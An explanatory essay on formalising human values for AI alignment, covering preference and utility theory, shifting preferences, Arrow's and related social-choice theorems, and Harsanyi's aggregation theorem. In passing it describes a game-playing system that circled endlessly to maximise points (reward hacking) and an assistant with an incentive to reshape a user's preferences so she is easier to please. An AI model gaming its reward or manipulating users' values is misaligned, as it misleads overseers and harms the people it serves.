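# Specifying human values formally across people and over time

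## What does it mean to specify human values formally?

Value specification is the part of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people would want) that deals with writing down what people care about. A specification is formal when it is in a form a machine can compute with, such as a ranking of options, a table of scores, or a rule of conduct. Most of the tools come from decision theory and economics, and they work best for one person whose preferences don't change, but AI systems serve many people, who disagree with one another and change their minds.

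*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. If the assistant keeps to the earlier request, it overrules what Alice wants now, but if it follows the later one, the earlier request was useless in exactly the situation she made it for. The assistant needs a rule for which request counts. More information about what Alice wants at either moment would not provide that rule, because both wishes are already clear.

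The same difficulty arises between people at a single moment. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A has two children and has waited a year; patient B has no children and has waited six. Some citizens would give the kidney to A because of the children, and others would give it to B because of the longer wait. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked survey participants about many pairs like this, and in their pilot study participants disagreed far more about some pairs than others. Alice's case has a complication that this simple version of the hospital's case lacks, because an assistant's actions can change what she wants over time.

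### Rankings, scores and rules

Anyone who wants to formalise values must first decide what the word means. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those a person's choices show), ideal preferences, interests and values. In Alice's kitchen, for example, her latest instruction is to order a burger, but the salad is probably in her interest. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. This use of preferences is disputed, but the standard definitions begin with them.

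A preference relation is a person's ranking of options. It records which of two options she prefers, or that she holds them equal. The relation is usually assumed to be complete, meaning that it covers every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers salad to soup and soup to a burger also prefers salad to a burger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* collects reasons to doubt that real people's preferences meet either condition. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Given a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, she may be indifferent between every two neighbours and still clearly prefer the first cup to the thousandth. The best-known defence of transitivity is that cyclic preferences cost money. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to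 C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, pays for C, then for B, then for A again, and ends up with the same stamp and 30 cents less.

A ranking shows which outcomes Alice prefers but not how strongly, so it does not show how large a risk of a burger she would take for a chance of a salad. A utility function adds this information by assigning numbers to outcomes so that she prefers the option with the higher expected number, even when the options are gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such numbers exist exactly when the preferences meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which must now hold for gambles as well as certain outcomes. The third, continuity, means that if Alice ranks salad over soup and soup over a burger, some gamble between salad and a burger is exactly as good to her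 as soup for certain. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* says the fourth, independence, means that an outcome independent of the choice should not affect the choice. For example, if Alice prefers salad to soup, she must also prefer a coin toss between salad and no dinner to a coin toss between soup and no dinner.

Alice's answers then determine the numbers. We can assign the burger a utility of 0 and the salad a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between soup for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of salad and a 30% chance of a burger, soup has a utility of 0.7. A fair coin toss between salad and burger has an expected utility of 0.5, so she prefers the soup. The values 10, 24 and 30 for burger, soup and salad would describe her equally well, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. For the same reason, we cannot tell from her numbers alone whether she cares more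 about dinner than her neighbour does.

An assistant acts again and again, and engineers therefore tend to score single steps. Their usual frame is the Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions open to the system;
- a transition function, which gives the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a numerical score to the move from state s, by action a, to state s′.

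A policy is a rule that says what the system does, possibly at random, in each situation. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards over the horizon, which is the number of steps that count. Suppose that a fast-food dinner gives a reward of 3 and a salad gives 2. Fast food leaves Alice with high blood pressure the next day half the time, salad never does, and each day of high blood pressure subtracts 4. The expected reward from a fast-food dinner is then 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Over ten evenings, the expected total is 10 for always choosing fast food, 20 for always choosing salad, and 15 for tossing a coin each evening.

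A reward function assigns the numerical score that an AI system learns to maximise. Developers often fit it to human judgments, but it represents human values only to the extent that the score tracks them. Gabriel describes a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its points. It went in circles, scored highly and never finished the race.

A policy can also represent values directly, without a score. Alice's first request was a policy of refusing her whenever she asks for unhealthy food. Rules like this are easy to check, but they leave out the reasons. In the example above, the best policy would be the same if salad earned 2.5, so someone who saw only the behavior could not recover the numbers.

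### When is a change a change of values?

A value change is a change in what a person or a society cares about. Several other things look much like it from outside.

A change of belief is the easiest to separate from a change of values. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, imagine somebody who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left-hand ticket has won. She then prefers that ticket, but only her information has changed, since she wanted a winning ticket all along. They call her preference for the left-hand ticket derived, and a preference that rests on no other preference fundamental. A new preference reflects only a change of belief if it follows from the old fundamental preferences together with the new information. This test is better than asking whether information set off the change, because news can also alter values directly. In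 another of their examples, an outgoing person loses his taste for company after a letter tells him that someone he loves has died. Given what he wanted before, the letter contains no reason to avoid parties, so it must have changed his values.

A person's circumstances can change while her beliefs and values stay the same. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants her assistant to serve it, and Carroll and colleagues think it debatable whether this should count as a change in her reward function.

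People's answers also contain noise. Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, with 60 pairs per session and three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, responses to the same pair changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when some features favoured one patient and some the other. Someone with fixed values who slipped on one answer in ten would fall within that range. But the researchers fitted a small statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and the agreement between two sessions' models fell as the gap between the sessions grew, which slips at a constant rate would not produce. Some participants seem to have relied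 on fewer features of the patients over time, but their choices alone don't show whether this was a considered judgment about what matters or a shortcut taken out of tiredness.

All four readings fit Alice. She may have had good test results (belief), come home from a long run (circumstance), or tapped the wrong button (noise), or she may have stopped caring so much about her health. An assistant ought to respond differently in each case, but it receives the same request in all four. Current techniques for learning reward functions do not separate these cases well. Carroll and colleagues point out that the learned reward function reflects the person's whole cognitive state at the time, including beliefs, mood and appetite. Correcting for this requires a further judgment about values. A designer might, for instance, score outcomes by what Alice would think if her beliefs were correct, but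 that means deciding to put her corrected judgments ahead of her actual ones.

### Putting the context into the function

One could argue that values never really change and only seem to because the options were described too coarsely. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss the best-known version of this argument, which the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker put forward in 1977. People who liked shoulder pads in the 1980s but not later may have wanted social distinction throughout, while the means of achieving it changed. The argument works for breakfast. If the state includes whether someone has already eaten, one fixed function can give breakfast a high score before the meal and a low score after it.

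Explaining every apparent change in preferences as a change in information, with tastes held constant, raises two problems. Heroin acts on the nervous system, where a person's preferences presumably reside, so this view needs an argument for why the drug leaves tastes unchanged. It also assumes that people have beliefs and preferences over an enormous list of finely described options, which is hard to believe of anyone.

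For a designer there is a more awkward problem, which remains even where the move succeeds. Put Alice's state of mind into the state and write down one function (the numbers are invented):

| Alice's state of mind | Assistant orders the burger | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Health-minded | −5 | 1 |
| Craving | 3 | −2 |

This function never changes. Tonight Alice is craving burgers. In the row for her present state of mind, ordering scores 3 and refusing scores −2. But the upper row shows how health-minded Alice evaluates the same evening, and there ordering scores −5 and refusing scores 1. People do hold views about what should happen to them in states of mind they are not now in. Carroll and colleagues mention the hypothetical case of being happily manipulated, which a person may condemn beforehand but would not mind at the time. The table does not determine which row the assistant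 should use. Using tonight's row means choosing to judge each moment by the values of the self who lives through it, which may be the right choice.

They also show that a fixed reward function is always available once somebody has chosen whose evaluation counts. Suppose that choice gives a score for each whole history, states of mind included. Each state can then carry the full record of everything so far, and the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the score of the whole history. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies, but the construction takes the choice of evaluation as an input. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that once a model includes preference change, alignment is underdetermined until someone says which of the evolving preferences should count. If the two rows are relabeled as the two groups of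 citizens and the columns as the two patients, a single function with "which group" among its inputs is equally unhelpful for allocating the kidney.

### Four things robustness could mean

A specification of values could be robust in four ways, and success in one does not bring the others with it.

A formal specification of human values could stay valid as those values change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) start from the premise that values change over time and differ between people. Scarcity in a person's formative years, for example, favours conformity and security, while stability leaves more room for autonomy and self-expression. A specification that fits one generation may therefore not fit the next. They worry most about value lock-in, in which an AI system or an institution keeps values fixed that people would otherwise have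 revised.

A formal specification of human values could be acceptable to groups who disagree. Gabriel thinks the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. This is a separate task from finding the true moral theory. For example, two groups of citizens might accept the same procedure for allocating kidneys even though they would have ranked two patients differently.

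A third sense concerns people who were not asked about their values. The kidney study had 1,410 participants, but its published results cover 404 of them, and any hospital that adopted a rule fitted to their answers would apply it to patients outside the survey. Gabriel asks what data an AI system should draw its conception of values from, and whether those data should include everyone's behaviour or leave out people who are manifestly unethical. Extending a specification beyond the sample also requires an assumption about how people resemble one another. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn all the reward functions a person might come to have, which assumes that different people in the same cognitive state evaluate things alike, so that a large and varied enough sample covers everybody. This assumption is plausible for choosing breakfast but much less so for deciding who should receive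 a kidney.

Finally, a specification could give the system no incentive to alter the values it measures. An objective contains an influence incentive when every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An assistant that maximises Alice's future satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she enjoys the burgers. The senses of robustness conflict here, because an objective that always follows Alice's newest preferences keeps up with every change in her but also rewards the assistant for making her easier to please.

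Most alignment methods assume one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues make this point about existing techniques in general, and Keswani and colleagues write that the standard approach in moral domains is to elicit people's preferences once. Under this approach, Alice's assistant would fit a score either in the week she made her first request or in the week she withdrew it, and apply that score every evening afterwards. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) surveys a growing body of work that tries to keep alignment responsive to gradual changes in norms and expectations.

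## Can many people's rankings be combined into one?

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or policy. When the hospital has to choose between two patients, majority voting is the natural rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two options it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds to a change of mind in the right direction. A third patient can break it. Suppose patient C, who is younger than A and B, also needs the kidney, and the citizens rank the three like this:

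| Share of citizens | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

A beats B by 65 to 35, because the 40% group and the 25% group both rank A higher. B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Every citizen has a transitive ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever patient the hospital picks, a majority would have preferred another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

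Voting in rounds only hides the problem, because whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the patient. If the hospital starts with A against B and the winner then faces C, C gets the kidney. If it starts with B against C, A gets it, and if it starts with A against C, B does.

### Arrow's theorem

In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form. There are at least three options and a finite number of people, each of whom submits a ranking, possibly with ties. The rule should meet five conditions:

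- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** its output is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- **Pareto condition:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the aggregate ranks x strictly above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if every person ranks x and y the same way in two combinations of rankings, the aggregate ranks x and y the same way in both.
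- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preference for one option over another always becomes the aggregate's, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved that no aggregation rule meets all five. Majority voting, for instance, meets every condition except social ordering.

The proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y, the aggregate ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them. The whole population is decisive by the Pareto condition. The task is to show that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

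If a group can decide the ranking of one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, it can decide the ranking of every pair. Suppose the aggregate ranks x above y whenever everyone in the group does and everyone else prefers y to x. Let the group's members rank x above y and y above z, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z. The aggregate ranks x above y by assumption and y above z by the Pareto condition, so it ranks x above z by transitivity. This holds however the others rank x against z, and by independence the position of y in anyone's ranking doesn't affect that comparison. The group can therefore decide x over z against any opposition. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

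Suppose we split a decisive group into two parts. The first part ranks A over B over C, the second ranks B over C over A, and everyone outside the group ranks C over A over B. These are the three rankings from the hospital. Both parts prefer B to C, so the aggregate ranks B above C. If the aggregate also ranks A above C, the first part is decisive by the previous step, because everyone else prefers C to A. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, so B is above A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so the second part is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

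The last step needs a finite population. Peter Fishburn found that the conditions do not require a dictator when the population is infinite, but Mihara proved that this exception does not hold for rules a machine can compute, as *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) recounts. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) proves a similar impossibility for rules that learn from a sample of people, and traces it to cyclic structure in the preferences the rule must handle.

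### Strategic answers and private matters

The hospital needs to choose one patient, not rank them all. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a result similar to Arrow's applies to rules that choose a single winner. Such rules are also open to strategic voting, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. Suppose a rule picks exactly one winner, without randomness, from any combination of rankings, and at least three options can win. If no voter can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking, the rule is a dictatorship.

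When the option with the most first places wins, voters can gain by misreporting their rankings. Suppose patient A would win with 40% if everyone were sincere. The 35% who rank A last prefer C to A, so they could pretend that C is their favourite, and C would then win with 60%. In this example a whole group has to misreport, but under every non-dictatorial rule of this kind there is some situation where a single voter can gain by doing so. An AI system that takes instructions from many people therefore cannot assume that the instructions are sincere.

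Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, published in 1970, is a proof that no rule can choose an option for every combination of rankings, obey the Pareto condition, and also give each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options. The final say is meant to protect private matters, such as what a person reads. In Sen's example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man has the final say over whether he reads it himself, Prude's preference rules out Prude reading it, and Lewd's rules out nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition rules out Lewd reading it, which is the only option left.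 An AI system that grants every unanimous wish therefore cannot also guarantee two of its users the final say over their own private matters.

### When more people join

A developer may collect judgments one country at a time, or keep adding new users. Two further conditions, reinforcement and participation, concern how the result changes as more people are added.

Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups would each choose an option, they still choose it when they merge. H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that among rules treating all voters alike and all options alike, only scoring rules satisfy it. (A technical continuity condition excludes versions that break ties with a second set of points.) A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking and adds them up. The best known is the Borda count, which with three options gives 2 points for first place, 1 for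 second and 0 for third.

Reinforcement conflicts with majority rule. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and a rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always picks such an option when there is one. In a group of three citizens, suppose two rank A over B over C and one ranks B over A over C. A is the Condorcet winner. In a second group of six, two citizens hold each of the rankings A over C over B, C over B over A, and B over A over C. These rankings form a balanced cycle, so any rule that treats all citizens alike and all options alike must declare a three-way tie. A is among the winners in both groups, so reinforcement requires A to win when they merge. But in the merged group of nine, B beats both A and C by 5 to 4, so every Condorcet-consistent rule must choose B. The Borda count still selects A, with 11 points to B's 10 and C's 6.

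A voting rule satisfies participation if a voter who votes honestly never gets a result she likes less than the one she would have got by not voting. Scoring rules satisfy it because a voter never gives more points to an option she likes less. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner violates participation when there are four or more options and enough voters.

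With three options, some of these rules avoid the problem in Moulin's result, but one simple rule does not. Suppose the hospital picks the Condorcet winner or, if there isn't one, the patient with the most first places. Four citizens rank A over C over B, two rank B over A over C, two rank C over A over B, and three rank C over B over A. A beats each of the others by 6 to 5 and gets the kidney. Now two more citizens join, both ranking B over A over C. B then beats A by 7 to 6, A beats C by 8 to 5, and C beats B by 9 to 4. There is no Condorcet winner, so C gets the kidney with five first places, against four each for A and B. By voting, the newcomers have changed the winner from their second choice to their last. A developer who wants to respect majorities therefore has to accept that some people may do better by withholding their feedback.

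### The ways out and what they cost

**Limiting the rankings.** Suppose the options lie on a line, such as how cautious an assistant should be with medical questions, and each person likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a transitive ranking with the median voter's favourite at the top. If 40% want a strict assistant, 25% a moderate one and 35% a permissive one, the moderate assistant beats the strict one by 60 to 40 and the permissive one by 65 to 35. The guarantee doesn't hold when people's views don't fit on a line. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, notes that no arrangement of the options makes Condorcet's cycle single-peaked. With three options on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last,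 but in the hospital example each patient is somebody's last choice. Discussion may bring people's preferences closer to a line, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence for this, but citizens who weigh children, waiting time and age can disagree along at least three lines.

One could ask less of the combined ranking by requiring transitivity only for strict preferences and letting ties be intransitive. Gibbard showed that if the other conditions stay, there is then an oligarchy, a group whose members determine the combined preference between two options whenever they all strictly prefer the same one. Each member can also veto any strict preference in the combined ranking that goes against her own.

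**Weakening independence.** The usual defence of independence is that it prevents spoilers. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, in which 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. Trump gets the most first places, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. Maskin argues that a weaker condition also prevents this. It lets the aggregate ranking of x and y depend on how many options each person ranks between them, as well as on which one she prefers. A larger gap in the ranking is some evidence of a stronger preference. Maskin shows that if an observer has no prior information distinguishing the options, the expected difference in utility between x and y is larger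 when a third option lies between them.

This change removes the impossibility. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets the weaker condition along with unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters and of options, positive responsiveness, a mild form of reinforcement, and continuity. At the hospital, the 65% who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, while the 35% who prefer B to A put C in between. Per hundred citizens, 65 each give A one point more than B, and 35 each give B two points more than A, so B finishes first with 110 points, against 105 for A and 85 for C. The drawback is that the Borda count overrules a 65% majority because of where people placed C, the patient who came last. It also makes the result depend on the list of options. This matters for language models because they produce many near-copies of the same answer, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues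 (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite electorates by adding an axiom that limits how much a small change in preferences can matter. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a finite version for more than three candidates. For exactly three candidates, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that are far from Borda but satisfy the weaker independence condition and several other sensible conditions.

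In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) combine another relaxed version of independence with five axioms and arrive at a method called Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. In the hospital example, that is the 60 to 40 majority for C over A, so A is undefeated and gets the kidney. Under Maskin's axioms, B gets it with the same rankings, so someone still has to decide which version of independence is right.

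**Measuring the violations.** *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) scores voting rules from 0 to 1 on independence and unanimity, instead of pass or fail. The independence score depends on how much the order of the other options changes when each option is removed in turn. The unanimity score depends on the pair of options on which the fewest voters agree with the outcome. If their share s is below one half, the score is s/(1 − s); otherwise it is 1. At the hospital, counting first places gives the order A, B, C. Removing B puts C ahead of A and the other removals change nothing, so the independence score is 2/3. Only 40% agree with A over C, so the unanimity score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The Borda order, B, A, C, scores lower, with 1/3 and about 0.54. Yet across 1,070 Scottish local elections, Borda scored highest on both measures among the five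 rules the paper compared. A rule's scores depend on the rankings it is applied to, so Scottish ballots are weak evidence of how it would score on rankings of a chatbot's answers. Arrow's theorem still holds, since a rule with a perfect independence score and a unanimity score above zero for every combination of rankings must be a dictatorship.

**Using chance.** The hospital could draw one citizen at random and follow her ranking, giving A a 40% chance, B 35% and C 25%. Nobody could gain by lying, and each citizen would have the same influence. But C could get the kidney even though 75% prefer B to C, and two hospitals with identical citizens could choose differently. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) favours a more selective lottery, the maximal lottery. No other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons, and it meets probabilistic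 versions of Arrow's conditions.

**Collecting more than rankings.** Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule receives only rankings and cannot compare one person's gain with another's loss. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) stresses that this assumption is often hidden, and that relaxing it makes non-dictatorial rules possible. Arrow made the assumption deliberately, because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Dropping it requires a common scale of utility, which the numbers from Alice's gambles do not provide. Maskin also warns that people who report how strongly they prefer an option have a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two options.

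### Does the theorem rule out universal alignment?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Mishra concludes that no unique voting protocol can align AI systems with everyone by democratic means, and that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) makes a similarly sweeping claim, that the diversity of human morality leaves the notion of a universally moral AI ill-defined.

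If universal alignment means that everyone gets the answer they prefer, then disagreement alone makes it impossible, as when 51% want one answer and 49% want another. Arrow's theorem does not apply to that case, because there are only two options and majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. Mishra accepts that an unhappy minority is a separate and obvious matter, and argues instead that no unique rule exists even for finding out what the majority wants. This claim is right, but it shows only that there are several candidate rules. Both the Borda count and Split Cycle count every citizen equally. Arrow's theorem implies that each must break one of Arrow's conditions for some combination of rankings, but a developer may have good reason to think that condition too strict, as Maskin does.

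Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, define an Arrovian impossibility as a requirement that no rule can meet for every set of inputs, and show that each particular set may still allow a decision that meets it. For example, if 90% of citizens ranked A first, majority voting would choose A. Finding out how often people's judgments of AI answers form cycles requires data.

Another problem with Mishra's argument from Sen's theorem is that its example doesn't produce a paradox. Two raters rank three possible answers about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that it is too complicated to classify (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Answer 2 is acceptable because B ranks it first, Mishra lets B decide both of the comparisons at issue, and the raters never agree that another answer is better. The paradox would appear if B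 ranked the answers 1, 2, 3 while A decided between 1 and 3 and B decided between 2 and 3.

Sen's theorem holds, but its limit, that a system can protect at most one person's private preferences, applies only if the system must also obey every unanimous preference, including preferences about other people's private lives. A developer could drop that requirement and let each user decide what her own assistant shows her. People would then sometimes end up like Prude and Lewd, with one outcome when both would have preferred another.

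Arrow's theorem implies that a developer who combines rankings of three or more options has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. Halpern and colleagues treat alignment as a choice among aggregation rules with different failings, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes the task as choosing a principled rule rather than finding one true preference. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) mentions a common way to avoid the choice, which is to fall back on the Pareto front, the set of options to which no other option is preferred by everyone. This leaves too much open. In the hospital example, all three patients are on the front because each is somebody's first choice.

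Mishra recommends building models for narrow groups of users and requiring developers to publish their voting rules. The theorem gives little support to narrow models, since it holds even for two people choosing among three options. A smaller group helps only if its members' preferences are similar enough to avoid cycles. The case for publication is much stronger, because the same citizens' rankings would give the kidney to A under one reasonable rule and to B under another. Nobody can check the hospital's decision without knowing which rule it used.

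## Can people's utilities be added up?

A rule that receives people's utility functions instead of their rankings can add those functions up. Harsanyi (1955) gave the best-known argument for doing so in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people (populations whose size changes need a separate treatment) and gambles whose probabilities everyone accepts. It has three assumptions:

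- Each person's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The group's combined preferences, or social preferences, satisfy the same four conditions.
- A strong form of the Pareto condition holds. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, they rank equally for society. If at least one person prefers the first gamble and nobody prefers the second, the first ranks higher.

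It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, with a positive weight aᵢ for each person:

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two people, Alice and her neighbour. Suppose social utility is 0 when both have a utility of 0, a₁ when Alice has 1 and her neighbour has 0, and a₂ when Alice has 0 and her neighbour has 1. An option that gives Alice 0.5 and her neighbour 0.3 gives them the same expected utilities as a lottery with a 50% chance that only Alice gets 1, a 30% chance that only her neighbour does, and a 20% chance that both get 0. Alice and her neighbour are indifferent between the option and the lottery, so society must be too. The option therefore has the same social utility as the lottery, which is 0.5a₁ + 0.3a₂.

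No such lottery matches an option that gives each of them 1. But a coin toss between that option and nothing gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, as does a coin toss between Alice's good option and her neighbour's. Society must rank the two tosses equally, so the option that gives each of them 1 has a social utility of a₁ + a₂. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use the same trick to prove the theorem for any number of people, and note that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake. The result is also fairly stable. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that social utility remains close to a weighted sum under small violations of the Pareto condition.

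The theorem does not fix the weights, and they can change which option ranks highest. Suppose an assistant orders one dinner for both neighbours. Alice's utilities for burger, soup and salad are 0, 0.7 and 1, and her neighbour's are 1, 0.4 and 0. With equal weights, soup has the highest total, at 1.1 against 1 for each of the others. Multiplying Alice's numbers by ten describes her preferences equally well, but salad then ranks highest with 10. If we multiply her neighbour's by ten instead, the burger ranks highest with 10. Calling the sum unweighted does not help, because one can always absorb the weights into the utility functions, as *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds a condition of impartiality, under which swapping people's utility levels makes no difference to society, but this only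 makes sense if the levels are already on a common scale.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had added up the wrong quantity. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose between gambles, while a utilitarian wants to add up how well their lives go. Alice's choices give soup a utility of 0.7, but that may be because she dislikes risk, and soup may do her only about half as much good as salad.

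Suppose everyone's welfare is the square of their utility, so that soup, with a utility of 0.7, gives Alice a welfare of 0.49. Harsanyi's sum then adds the square roots of people's welfare. If one option gives two people a welfare of 0.49 each and another gives them 1 and 0.04, the first has the larger sum of utilities (1.4 against 1.2), but the second has the larger total welfare (1.04 against 0.98). Choosing the first fits utilitarianism less well than prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The economist John Weymark made the related point that other numerical scales represent the same preferences, and that on most of them social utility is no longer a plain sum.

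In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) start their reply with an observer who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare. They assume only that each person's welfare numbers rank the outcomes in the same order as her preferences. They then require that the observer's ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions.

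The square-root scale fails this requirement. Total welfare is 1 if the first person has a welfare of 1 and the second has 0, if they swap places, or if each has 0.5, so the observer ranks all three cases equally. Harsanyi's formula gives these cases social utilities of a₁, a₂ and about 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂. If the first two are equal, the third is about 1.41 times as large, so the formula can't match the observer's ranking. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that every welfare scale fails in a similar way unless it is a linear rescaling of the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

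Utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's conditions can use the proof to answer Sen. But it gives a prioritarian no reason to abandon the square roots, and Fleurbaey and Mongin say that it doesn't establish utilitarianism. It also allows the weights to be unequal.

Greaves thinks the dispute is about words. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, she argues that before decision theory, "well-being" did not refer to any one of the numerical scales that fit a person's ordering of outcomes. On her view, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make the older term precise, not confusing utility with well-being. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that some of Harsanyi's defenders appeal to, but he does not think it settles the dispute.

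Whatever "utility" should mean, the choice of scale affects what an AI system does. If the system learns utilities from people's choices between gambles and scales each person's from 0 to 1, cautious people will have high utilities for middling options. Adding up the utilities will then favour those options, even if they do people little good.

### Fair lotteries

In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that social preferences satisfy independence. Suppose two patients, A and B, have equal claims to a kidney, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. With equal weights, the sum is 1 whether the hospital gives the kidney to A, gives it to B, or tosses a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives both patients what he called a "fair shake".

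Anyone who prefers the toss to both certain outcomes violates independence. The toss gives the kidney to A on heads and B on tails. Compared with giving it to A for certain, the toss differs only on tails, so if the toss is better, independence implies that it is better for B to have the kidney than A. Comparing the toss with giving the kidney to B for certain implies the opposite. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of a fair chance conflict with independence.

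Harsanyi argued in 1975 that people who act for others should follow "higher standards of rationality" than they follow in private. Sen replied that he did not think a higher standard required accepting the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) supports Sen's view, arguing that a higher standard could mean being more cautious with other people's welfare than with one's own, which Harsanyi's conditions rule out.

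Another reply keeps independence but describes the outcomes more fully. Suppose that losing after a fair toss has a utility of 0.1 and losing without one has a utility of 0. The sum is then 1.1 with the toss and 1 without it, so the hospital can prefer the toss while satisfying every condition. *Fairness and risk attitudes* cautions that this leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do so without contradictions.

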